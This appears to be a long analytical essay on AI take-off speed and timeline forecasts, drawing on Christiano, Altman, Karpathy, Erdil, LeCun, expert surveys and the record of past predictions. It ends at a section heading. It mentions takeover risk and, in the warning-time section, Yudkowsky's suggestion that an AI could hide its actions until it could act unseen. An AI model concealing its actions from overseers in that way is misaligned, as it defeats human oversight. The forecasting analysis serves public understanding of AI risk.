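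These examples show that the second premise doesn't always hold, but they are weaker evidence for a sudden change in the world. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and the first reactor produced about half a watt. Both technologies crossed a sharp threshold but then needed years of improvement before they mattered much to anyone else. The atomic bomb was different because the first working bomb could destroy a city. So Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that the first AI to cross the threshold will be more like the bomb than the airplane, and he offers self-improvement.

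Yudkowsky also doubts that useful AI would show up in economic output in time to give warning. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but an AI that escapes human control doesn't need their permission. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until the end. On this view, the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring would keep anyone watching the economy from seeing that superintelligence was close.

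### Christiano's forecast in 2026

A "slow" take-off can still come soon. In a November 2026 interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, his view had changed because of the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and because of METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

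This forecast is hard to reconcile with a slow take-off by Christiano's own test. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and doubled world output within the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first, because the economy has been growing at its usual rate. Christiano already gave a fast take-off about one chance in three during the earlier debate, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

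The take-off could also count as slow under this test even if machines had overtaken people years earlier. The need for new factories, power plants and permits might hold the economy back so much that output took four years to double after superintelligence arrived. The test measures economic growth, which may not be what matters most for keeping control of AI.

If better AI quickly has larger effects, as his second premise holds, customers should be paying much more for it. But in the same interview, Patel asked why AI revenue was growing more slowly if progress had doubled in speed. The latest gains may be mostly in work that few customers buy, such as mathematics and AI research. Progress in the laboratory could then still be continuous, but people outside it would see less of it than Christiano expected in 2018.

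Christiano now thinks there is "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, judges that Christiano is describing much the same world as he might have in 2016, apart from the timing. That seems right, because Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is automating more and more of AI development, which is how he expected self-improvement to begin when he wrote his essay. He now expects self-improvement to go through the intermediate stages much sooner.

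### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman also expects superintelligence soon, and he gives a reassuring account of how it will arrive. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started", even though robots weren't yet walking the streets and people still died of disease. He had heard from scientists that AI made them two or three times as productive. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and expected other feedback loops to add to it. AI earns money that pays for more data centers, and robots might one day build more robots and chip factories.

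He called this gentle because people get used to each advance. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He thinks progress is one smooth curve, even though it looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

An exponential curve looks like this from every point on it. A quantity that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger in ten years, and was about a thousandth of its current size ten years ago. So the image explains how very fast growth could feel ordinary to people living through it, but it doesn't show that AI will follow such a curve or that people will be able to keep up.

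Earlier in the year, Altman (2025) had argued in a post called *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each further step then costs perhaps ten times as much as the one before, so a small increase in spending is unlikely to produce a sudden leap. But he also thinks the value of each step rises faster than exponentially. If value rises more than tenfold with each tenfold increase in cost, each step is a better investment than the last, and spending should keep growing.

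This argument coherently explains how steady gains in ability could have accelerating effects. But its claim about value is doubtful, because it depends on customers finding uses for each new model quickly enough to pay for the next.

Altman sounded less relaxed by the end of 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that on November 30 he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which could be raised as safety measures improve. A week later, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported his view that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He said he wasn't very confident that companies could start full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it may go. He hasn't withdrawn his claim that progress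 will follow a smooth curve, but he no longer seems to think this is enough to make it safe.

### Karpathy and the march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, defended a slower kind of continuous progress when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. He thought AGI was about a decade away because researchers would need that long to work through the problems with the AI agents of the time, which lacked continual learning and were not good enough at using computers, among other things.

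His experience at Tesla made him wary of impressive demonstrations. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first "nine" of reliability. Going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. In his five years or so at Tesla, the team got through perhaps two or three nines.

Some arithmetic shows why the later nines matter. Suppose a job has twenty steps, and an error in any of them ruins it:

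| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing the whole job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Each row takes the same amount of work, but most of the benefit comes with the second nine. An employer would reject the system at 90% but might well adopt it at 99%. At Tesla's pace, that change would take around two years. If developers got through a nine in two months, the employer would see something like a jump, even though the engineers had made steady progress.

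Something like this happened to Karpathy himself. In October 2025 he had found coding agents of little use for his own project. The following January he wrote that his use of agents had risen from about 20% of his coding to about 80% between November and December. He was revising his opinion of coding agents, not giving a new date for AGI, and programming is unusually easy to check. Still, his experience is some evidence against the view that equal amounts of work bring equally small changes in practice.

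Karpathy also expected no visible break in economic growth. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and couldn't find it, because each spread gradually and became part of the same growth of around 2% a year. He regarded AI as a continuation of long-running automation. Patel objected that AI could replace labor itself, which earlier tools had not done. When Karpathy replied that a sudden jump in growth had no precedent, Patel pointed to the Industrial Revolution, which had raised growth from perhaps 0.2% to 2% a year.

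Patel's example is a precedent for much higher growth but not for a sudden change, since the increase took generations. Another tenfold increase would bring growth to 20%, slightly more than Christiano's four-year doubling requires. Karpathy's evidence from computers and phones is convincing for an AI that remains a tool people use, but less convincing for one that can do a whole job and that its owner can copy.

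### Erdil and Besiroglu: explosive growth without a software explosion

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have taken the possibility of such copying seriously for years. Both worked at the research group Epoch AI before they helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In a 2023 paper, they argued that AI capable of broadly replacing human labor could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to around 30% a year. They considered this plausible but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

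Their main mechanism is that if machines do the work, investment can expand the workforce. Today a company can use its profits to buy more machines, but an economy can't quickly produce more adult workers. Suppose the hardware to do one job costs $100,000 and earns $30,000 a year after running costs. If the owners reinvest all those earnings and the return stays the same, their workforce grows by 30% a year. This growth needs chips, electricity and factories as well as software.

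Erdil and Besiroglu had longer timelines than most people who expect explosive growth. When Patel interviewed them in April 2025, Erdil guessed that AI would be able to replace remote workers around 2045. They argued that AI had gained major abilities, such as playing games, using language and reasoning, only with enormous increases in computing power, and that it still lacked several others. They also doubted that automating AI researchers would be enough, because research needs experiments and data too. They compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", which picks out one input from a change that involved many.

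Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has shortened his timeline somewhat. His median date for full automation is now 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), only five years earlier than his old date for a milestone that was no more demanding. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, AI will enormously speed up its own development using a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo, in the same conversation, puts the chance above 50%. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

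Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their forecast dates suggest. Neither thinks a roughly one-in-five chance of such a change would justify carrying on as usual, and they agreed that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

### What they share with LeCun, and where they part

Christiano, Altman, Karpathy and Erdil all agree with LeCun that weaker systems will come before superintelligence and that nobody is likely to switch it on one morning without precursors. They differ from him, and from one another, about how long this will take and how much remains to be invented:

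| | Date or pace | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One chance in three of superintelligence within a year of November 2026, without a slowdown | AI increasingly automates the improvement of existing methods |
| Altman | The singularity is close | The insights behind current models "will take us very far" |
| Karpathy | AGI in about a decade, as of October 2025 | Current models need continual learning and other additions |
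| Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation | More abilities, computing power and data, in an economy that automates broadly |
| LeCun | At least a decade and probably much more, as of 2024 | A new architecture with a learned world model |

Karpathy mostly agrees with LeCun on the date and on the missing abilities, but he would add them to systems that build on LLMs. Christiano and LeCun are furthest apart, although both believe that precursors come first. LeCun uses that belief to dismiss a takeover as science fiction, while Christiano uses it to argue for an immediate pause in work on better training algorithms. The belief settles very little without an estimate of how quickly the precursors follow one another.

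### How much warning continuous progress gives

A slow take-off should give people time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten explains that they could test AI systems slightly below human level, see how these behave and involve governments before the situation became desperate. With a sudden take-off, safety researchers would have to prepare everything in advance, without being able to experiment on anything similar. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this reason that time during take-off is worth more than time before it.

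But the value of a warning depends on how quickly people can respond. If a law takes two years to pass and AI capability grows smoothly, doubling every two years, the law will apply to systems twice as capable as those its drafters had in mind. If capability grows just as smoothly but doubles every four months, the systems will be 64 times as capable.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson modelled a fast but continuous take-off. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and at most another year to become significantly superhuman. Astral Codex Ten compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the next but the descent is still dangerous.

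People may also fail to use the time they have. Yudkowsky gave the example of Covid. Its waves were fairly predictable, but regulators kept to their usual pace, and rich countries built few extra vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. He also suggested that an AI able to hide most of its actions might wait until it could hide all of them. Its abilities could then grow smoothly while outsiders saw little change until it acted.

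The events of late 2026 support both sides. AI companies responded to signs of acceleration. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A sudden jump would have left it no time to do this. But these delays last only weeks, and Christiano thinks the companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for them to notice in time when things start to go wrong.

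There probably won't be a clear moment to react to, either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement won't begin on a particular day, and that people's ability to change course will probably disappear gradually. He thinks a sound plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

Security illustrates the problem most clearly. Christiano wants companies to protect their models and methods before improving their algorithms further, because a company that slowed down later could lose its lead to whoever had stolen its work. He estimates that putting this protection in place would take at least several months, possibly six to twelve. He also gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving in about the same time.

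## What experts and forecasters expect, and how their forecasts have fared

Christiano's forecast is unusually early. Most surveyed experts expect even human-level AI to take decades. Their forecasts differ partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they were asked about different things. Changing a question's wording can move the median answer by many years.

### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

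The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

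The institute defined AGI for this survey as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. Panelists gave the chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a quarter of the probability before about 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

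So 2050 isn't the year by which the median expert thinks AGI as likely as not, because it leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057.

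The question is also about the panel's opinion, which may lag behind the technology. An expert who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2040. The arguments over GPT-6 Astra make such a delay plausible. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone differently, as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which demands more skill than beating the 90th percentile.

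The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to a similar question when LEAP began in 2025. It had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each description. It first reported the experts' answer for rapid progress, 23%, as if it were the chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

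The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks 95% of the panel would recognize it if it happened. If progress is only moderate, the expert thinks 15% of the panel would still call it rapid. The expected share of the panel calling progress rapid is then 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%, or 23%, more than twice the chance of rapid progress.

Medians also hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own stated uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence was imminent.

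The panel nevertheless expects AI to be very important. In the 2026 survey, experts rated its likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, they gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The top choice, Level 8, fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity. But the experts also gave a combined 35% chance to Levels 9 and 10, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. Some of them apparently expect enormous effects without AGI as the survey defines it, although the comparison is rough, because a few very confident people can raise an average without changing a median.

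Panelists' views changed slowly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who also answered in mid-2025, expected impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap*, a study by Anthropic researchers Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), shows the sharpest difference between two groups. In August 2026, the researchers asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. The table combines their main findings with figures from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

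| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less (adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
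| Median US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Sacher and colleagues calculated the 17.1% growth figure with an economic model that converted each person's beliefs about time saved at work into growth. Nobody in the survey forecast that figure directly. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in under four and a half years, close to the four-year doubling in Christiano's test for a slow take-off. Even the public's answers imply growth well above the usual 2% or so.

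A Nobel-level discovery is a much less demanding milestone than AGI, because a system could make one in chemistry and still be unable to run a small office. The 39% figure is therefore compatible with LEAP's much later date for AGI.

Staff and the public reason about jobs in much the same way. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the relationship is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups mainly disagree about what AI will be able to do. This makes the gap harder to explain as a difference in economic theory, such as the one between Narayanan and *AI 2027* over diffusion. But staff also see much bigger time savings in their work today, so some of the gap may come from their jobs, since current AI is better suited to programming than to nursing.

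### Why researchers answered both 2047 and 2116

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 researchers responded in October 2023, about 15% of those invited. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. Others gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 2116.

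*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, explains the later date by saying that it requires economic deployment as well as capability. This is a poor explanation, because AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility and not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later.

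The most likely explanation is that the two groups pictured different things. Respondents asked about all occupations first considered several particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected machines to take over very late. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon or a priest has a concrete reason to answer "not for a very long time". The phrase "every task" is abstract and may bring to mind the tasks researchers use to test AI. Nobody knows which group's answers were closer to what researchers would say after thinking it over.

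AI Impacts found another such effect when it asked some people for the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and others for the chance that it would be reached within a given number of years. The second question tends to produce later dates.

The medians were also unstable over time. A year earlier, researchers had given 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. The two dates moved by 13 and 48 years between nearly identical surveys, and ChatGPT came out in between. Wording doesn't always matter so much, however. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that its 2023 survey had four versions of a question about whether advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Three of the medians were 5% and the other was 10%.

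For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked researchers in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was even odds by 2040–2050, rising to nine in ten by 2075. The 2023 respondents chose about the same date, 2047, for a machine that does everything better than anyone and costs less, so in effect expectations had become much bolder.

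AI Impacts ran a later round in 2024, published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle summarizes the researchers' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One forecast from this round has already failed badly. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and a mathematician working with Claude has since proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

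*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and computing-power models mostly put AGI in the 2030s. The models are based on the assumption that the amount of computation largely determines ability, which LeCun and Sutton dispute.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines had become better at every task, and to say what would follow. The median answers in 2022 were:

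| Result of machine intelligence | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress becomes dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

So the median researcher thought a dramatic acceleration was very likely eventually but unlikely to happen immediately. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had similarly expected superintelligence to follow within about thirty years. These answers favor a take-off over decades, but they count from a late starting point. By the time a machine does every task better and more cheaply than people, much of what Christiano would call the take-off has already happened. The table doesn't include any acceleration before that point.

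Another question described the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, slightly more than half of respondents gave this argument at least "about an even chance" of being broadly correct. This fits poorly with the 20% for a tenfold speedup within two years, though the two questions cover different lengths of time. They also have different starting points, since the argument starts when AI does the research, which could come before or after the other question's milestone.

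Forecasters have been more skeptical of a smaller speedup if it has to come soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance of AI progress speeding up threefold, so that progress like that of the six years from 2018 to 2024 would take two. Specialists in forecasting AI gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters raised their estimate only to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

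Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and academia in August and September 2025. Both groups accepted that AI might come to improve itself, but the academics were more doubtful that growth would be explosive. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Worry about the pace has since spread. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

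### What doubts about scaling imply about dates

The most quoted evidence for the skeptics is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in a March 2025 report. Of the 475 people surveyed, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This result supports LeCun and Sutton on the need for new ideas, but it gives little indication of when those ideas will come. Two people who think scaling will fail would give the AAAI the same answer even if one expected the missing method next year and the other next century. Sutton, for example, thinks LLMs lack something essential but still gives human-level AI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2030.

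What counts as a "current approach" also changes over time. In early 2025, long reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was new, and some respondents may have counted it while others didn't. Companies have also never relied on scaling alone. Genewein and colleagues collected estimates that better algorithms produce a threefold gain each year, so a forecast of early AGI can include many new ideas. The survey is evidence against the view that today's methods will be sufficient without changes, but it would be evidence against early AGI only if respondents had also said that the changes would take a long time.

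### Dates from named people

When well-known people give dates, they usually have different milestones in mind. The most precise recent forecast is from the *AI 2027* group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They call AI that is better than top human experts at virtually every task "top-expert-dominating AI".

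| Who | What would arrive | Date given | When they said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AI with a world model, memory, reasoning and planning at the human level | At least a decade and probably much more | 2024 |
| Sutton | Human-level AI | Perhaps 5, 10 or even 20 years | July 2026 |
| Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive abilities that people have | Five to ten years | 2025 |
| Altman | The "singularity" | Humanity is on its eve; no year | Late 2026 |
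| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | The equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data center | 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | Early 2025 |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs | AI that passes at least three of five tests, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not by the end of 2029 | 2022, in an offer of a bet |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | November 2026 |
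| Authors of *AI 2027* | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. If a data center full of AI mathematicians and programmers existed in 2027 but AI still couldn't cook in a stranger's kitchen in 2029, Amodei and Marcus could both claim to have been right. Other forecasts conflict. If top-expert-dominating AI existed in 2027, LeCun would be wrong about the date, whatever its architecture.

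The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their dates several times. At the end of 2025, their new model put the full automation of coding years later than before. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved it earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models' time horizons kept growing quickly and partly because a new Anthropic model impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

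Then METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues had thought this very unlikely. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave it less than a 4% chance of happening by that month. They responded by moving their forecast dates earlier. Forecasters should revise their dates when they are surprised, but this revision also shows how much a date can depend on one report about one company.

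Other people changed their minds too. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly. METR measured progress in AI research, and Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines often accept that AI will automate this work. They doubt that an AI that excels at it will soon become an expert at everything else, because it would need data from other fields. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so it shouldn't change their minds about it. The objection is sound for these people, but anyone who doubted that AI would automate AI research should have revised their forecast.

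### Forecasters who expected too little

Forecasters have underestimated AI on most of the questions that can now be checked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and experts on the subject 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

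A single miss proves little, because an event with a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 tries. But later forecasts missed in the same direction:

| Forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro), late 2025 | Median expert: 14% solved in 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, spring 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
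| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The expert forecast for programming is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and most of the outcomes are from Todd. Math, programming and programmers' spending on AI all depend on the same unexpectedly fast progress, so the five failures are closer to one big mistake than to five independent ones, though that mistake lasted for years.

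The forecasts for software tasks suggest that this happened because the median expert expected progress to slow. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours at 80% reliability. The median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours, which implied a doubling time of about seven months. Kokotajlo and colleagues had just estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for METR's measurements, which would have given about 5.5 to 6.4 hours. The release of one model brought the result close to the year-end forecast before the survey had closed.

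Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI was a real possibility by 2030, made a similar mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, but it was unclear whether this would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued. Todd had also misread low scores. A model that improves from 2% to 4% on a hard test may be making as much progress as one that improves from 10% to 20%, since both scores doubled. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

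The same forecasters did well on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and there haven't been any, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. So the forecasters were too cautious about AI's abilities, but about right on how quickly these would change everything else.

### Dates that passed and limits that fell

AI enthusiasts have a long history of predicting progress too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's forecast as a miss, along with Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and Altman's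 that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true.

Five forecasts is a small sample, and the site chooses the loudest ones, which are likely to be the most extreme. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. By September 2026, AI was writing nearly all the code at many software companies, so Amodei's forecast was much closer than Hinton's. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were generally only a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

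Kokotajlo's first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is a better test of an enthusiast because he wrote it in August 2021, before ChatGPT. He described chatbots with huge numbers of users, companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model, and much hype before the products were very useful. Some abilities arrived sooner than he expected. In his story, AI learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta had a strong player in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories by the middle of the decade, which has happened much less than he imagined. He forecast the technology remarkably well, but people remember the scenario partly because it succeeded, while many others from 2021 have been forgotten.

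*AI 2027* has also done fairly well, but events have lagged behind it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace by the end of 2025. They raised this to roughly 75% in July 2026. They published the scenario in April 2025, so an event it puts 32 months later, at the end of 2027, would slip to about May 2029 at 65% of the predicted pace and to late 2028 at 75%. Revenue has run ahead of the scenario, whose leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. METR's estimate would also put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario.

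Skeptics have made a different mistake, claiming that LLMs could not do things they later did. In 2022 LeCun told Fridman that no LLM, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models could answer such questions within about a year. His 2024 claim that LLMs can't really reason also looks wrong now, as does Byrnes's expectation of a plateau. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but according to Todd it was one of the few forecasts that turned out to be right.

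LLMs may still lack something important, even though these predictions failed. LeCun meant his example to illustrate missing physical understanding, and a model can answer a question about a table without being able to clear one. Skeptics were also right to doubt Musk's and Hinton's dates, and released models still lack continual learning. But one success is enough to refute a skeptic who says that LLMs can't do a specific task. Predicting that AGI is decades away is much safer because the prediction can't fail for years, which makes the skeptics' record on dates look better than it would if they had made more short-term predictions.

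### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The way each group of experts was selected may skew its forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 85% of the researchers invited didn't answer, and those who did may be more interested in the future of AI than their colleagues. LEAP's panelists agree to answer surveys for three years, which people with the most demanding jobs at AI companies may be less willing to do. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on politics and world events, where little usually changes within a few months, so predicting small changes tends to be accurate. The same habit leads to large errors when the quantity being forecast doubles every four months.

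Anthropic expects powerful AI soon, and people who think this is nonsense seldom apply to work there. Its employees also benefit if investors and customers share their expectations. Some of their confidence may instead come from better information, since they can see new models before anyone else, but the survey can't separate these causes.

Skeptics have interests too. An academic whose research isn't about scaling has a professional reason to hope that scaling fails, and the AAAI's respondents were mostly academics. LeCun and Sutton are trying to raise or spend large sums on alternatives to LLMs, which would be worth less if LLMs were enough. Marcus has built much of his public career on the limits of deep learning. *AI 2027* was written by people who don't sell AI, but they gained influence as the scenario did, and they graded it themselves. Todd writes a newsletter about AGI and selected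 the forecasts for his own comparison.

A known bias does less harm if it is consistent enough to correct. Anyone who had read the company heads' six-month forecasts as eighteen months would have predicted products and benchmarks well since early 2025. It is much less clear how to adjust their dates for AGI and superintelligence, because few of those dates have passed and the people who gave them disagree about what would count as success.

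## Whether progress has come in steps or in jumps

The failed forecasts of the past two years don't show that AI progress was sudden, because forecasters can be badly wrong even about a technology that advances without jumps if they extrapolate from the wrong trend. We can test for jumps by comparing each advance with the progress before it. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has done this for AI and dozens of older technologies.

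### Measuring a jump in years

Grace measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where the record rating jumped in 2007 by a little over five years of progress. To use invented numbers, if the record had been rising by 40 points a year and a new program raised it by 210 points at once, the jump would be 210 ÷ 40, or 5.25 years.

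The result depends on the data and on what size of jump you count. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a later and wider study, describes progress in chess as so smooth that a single point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, is "eye-catching". The same project's other account differs by a year on the date of the jump and by about a year on its size. The jump made little difference outside chess, because a computer had already beaten the world champion in 1997.

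### What caused the large jumps of the past

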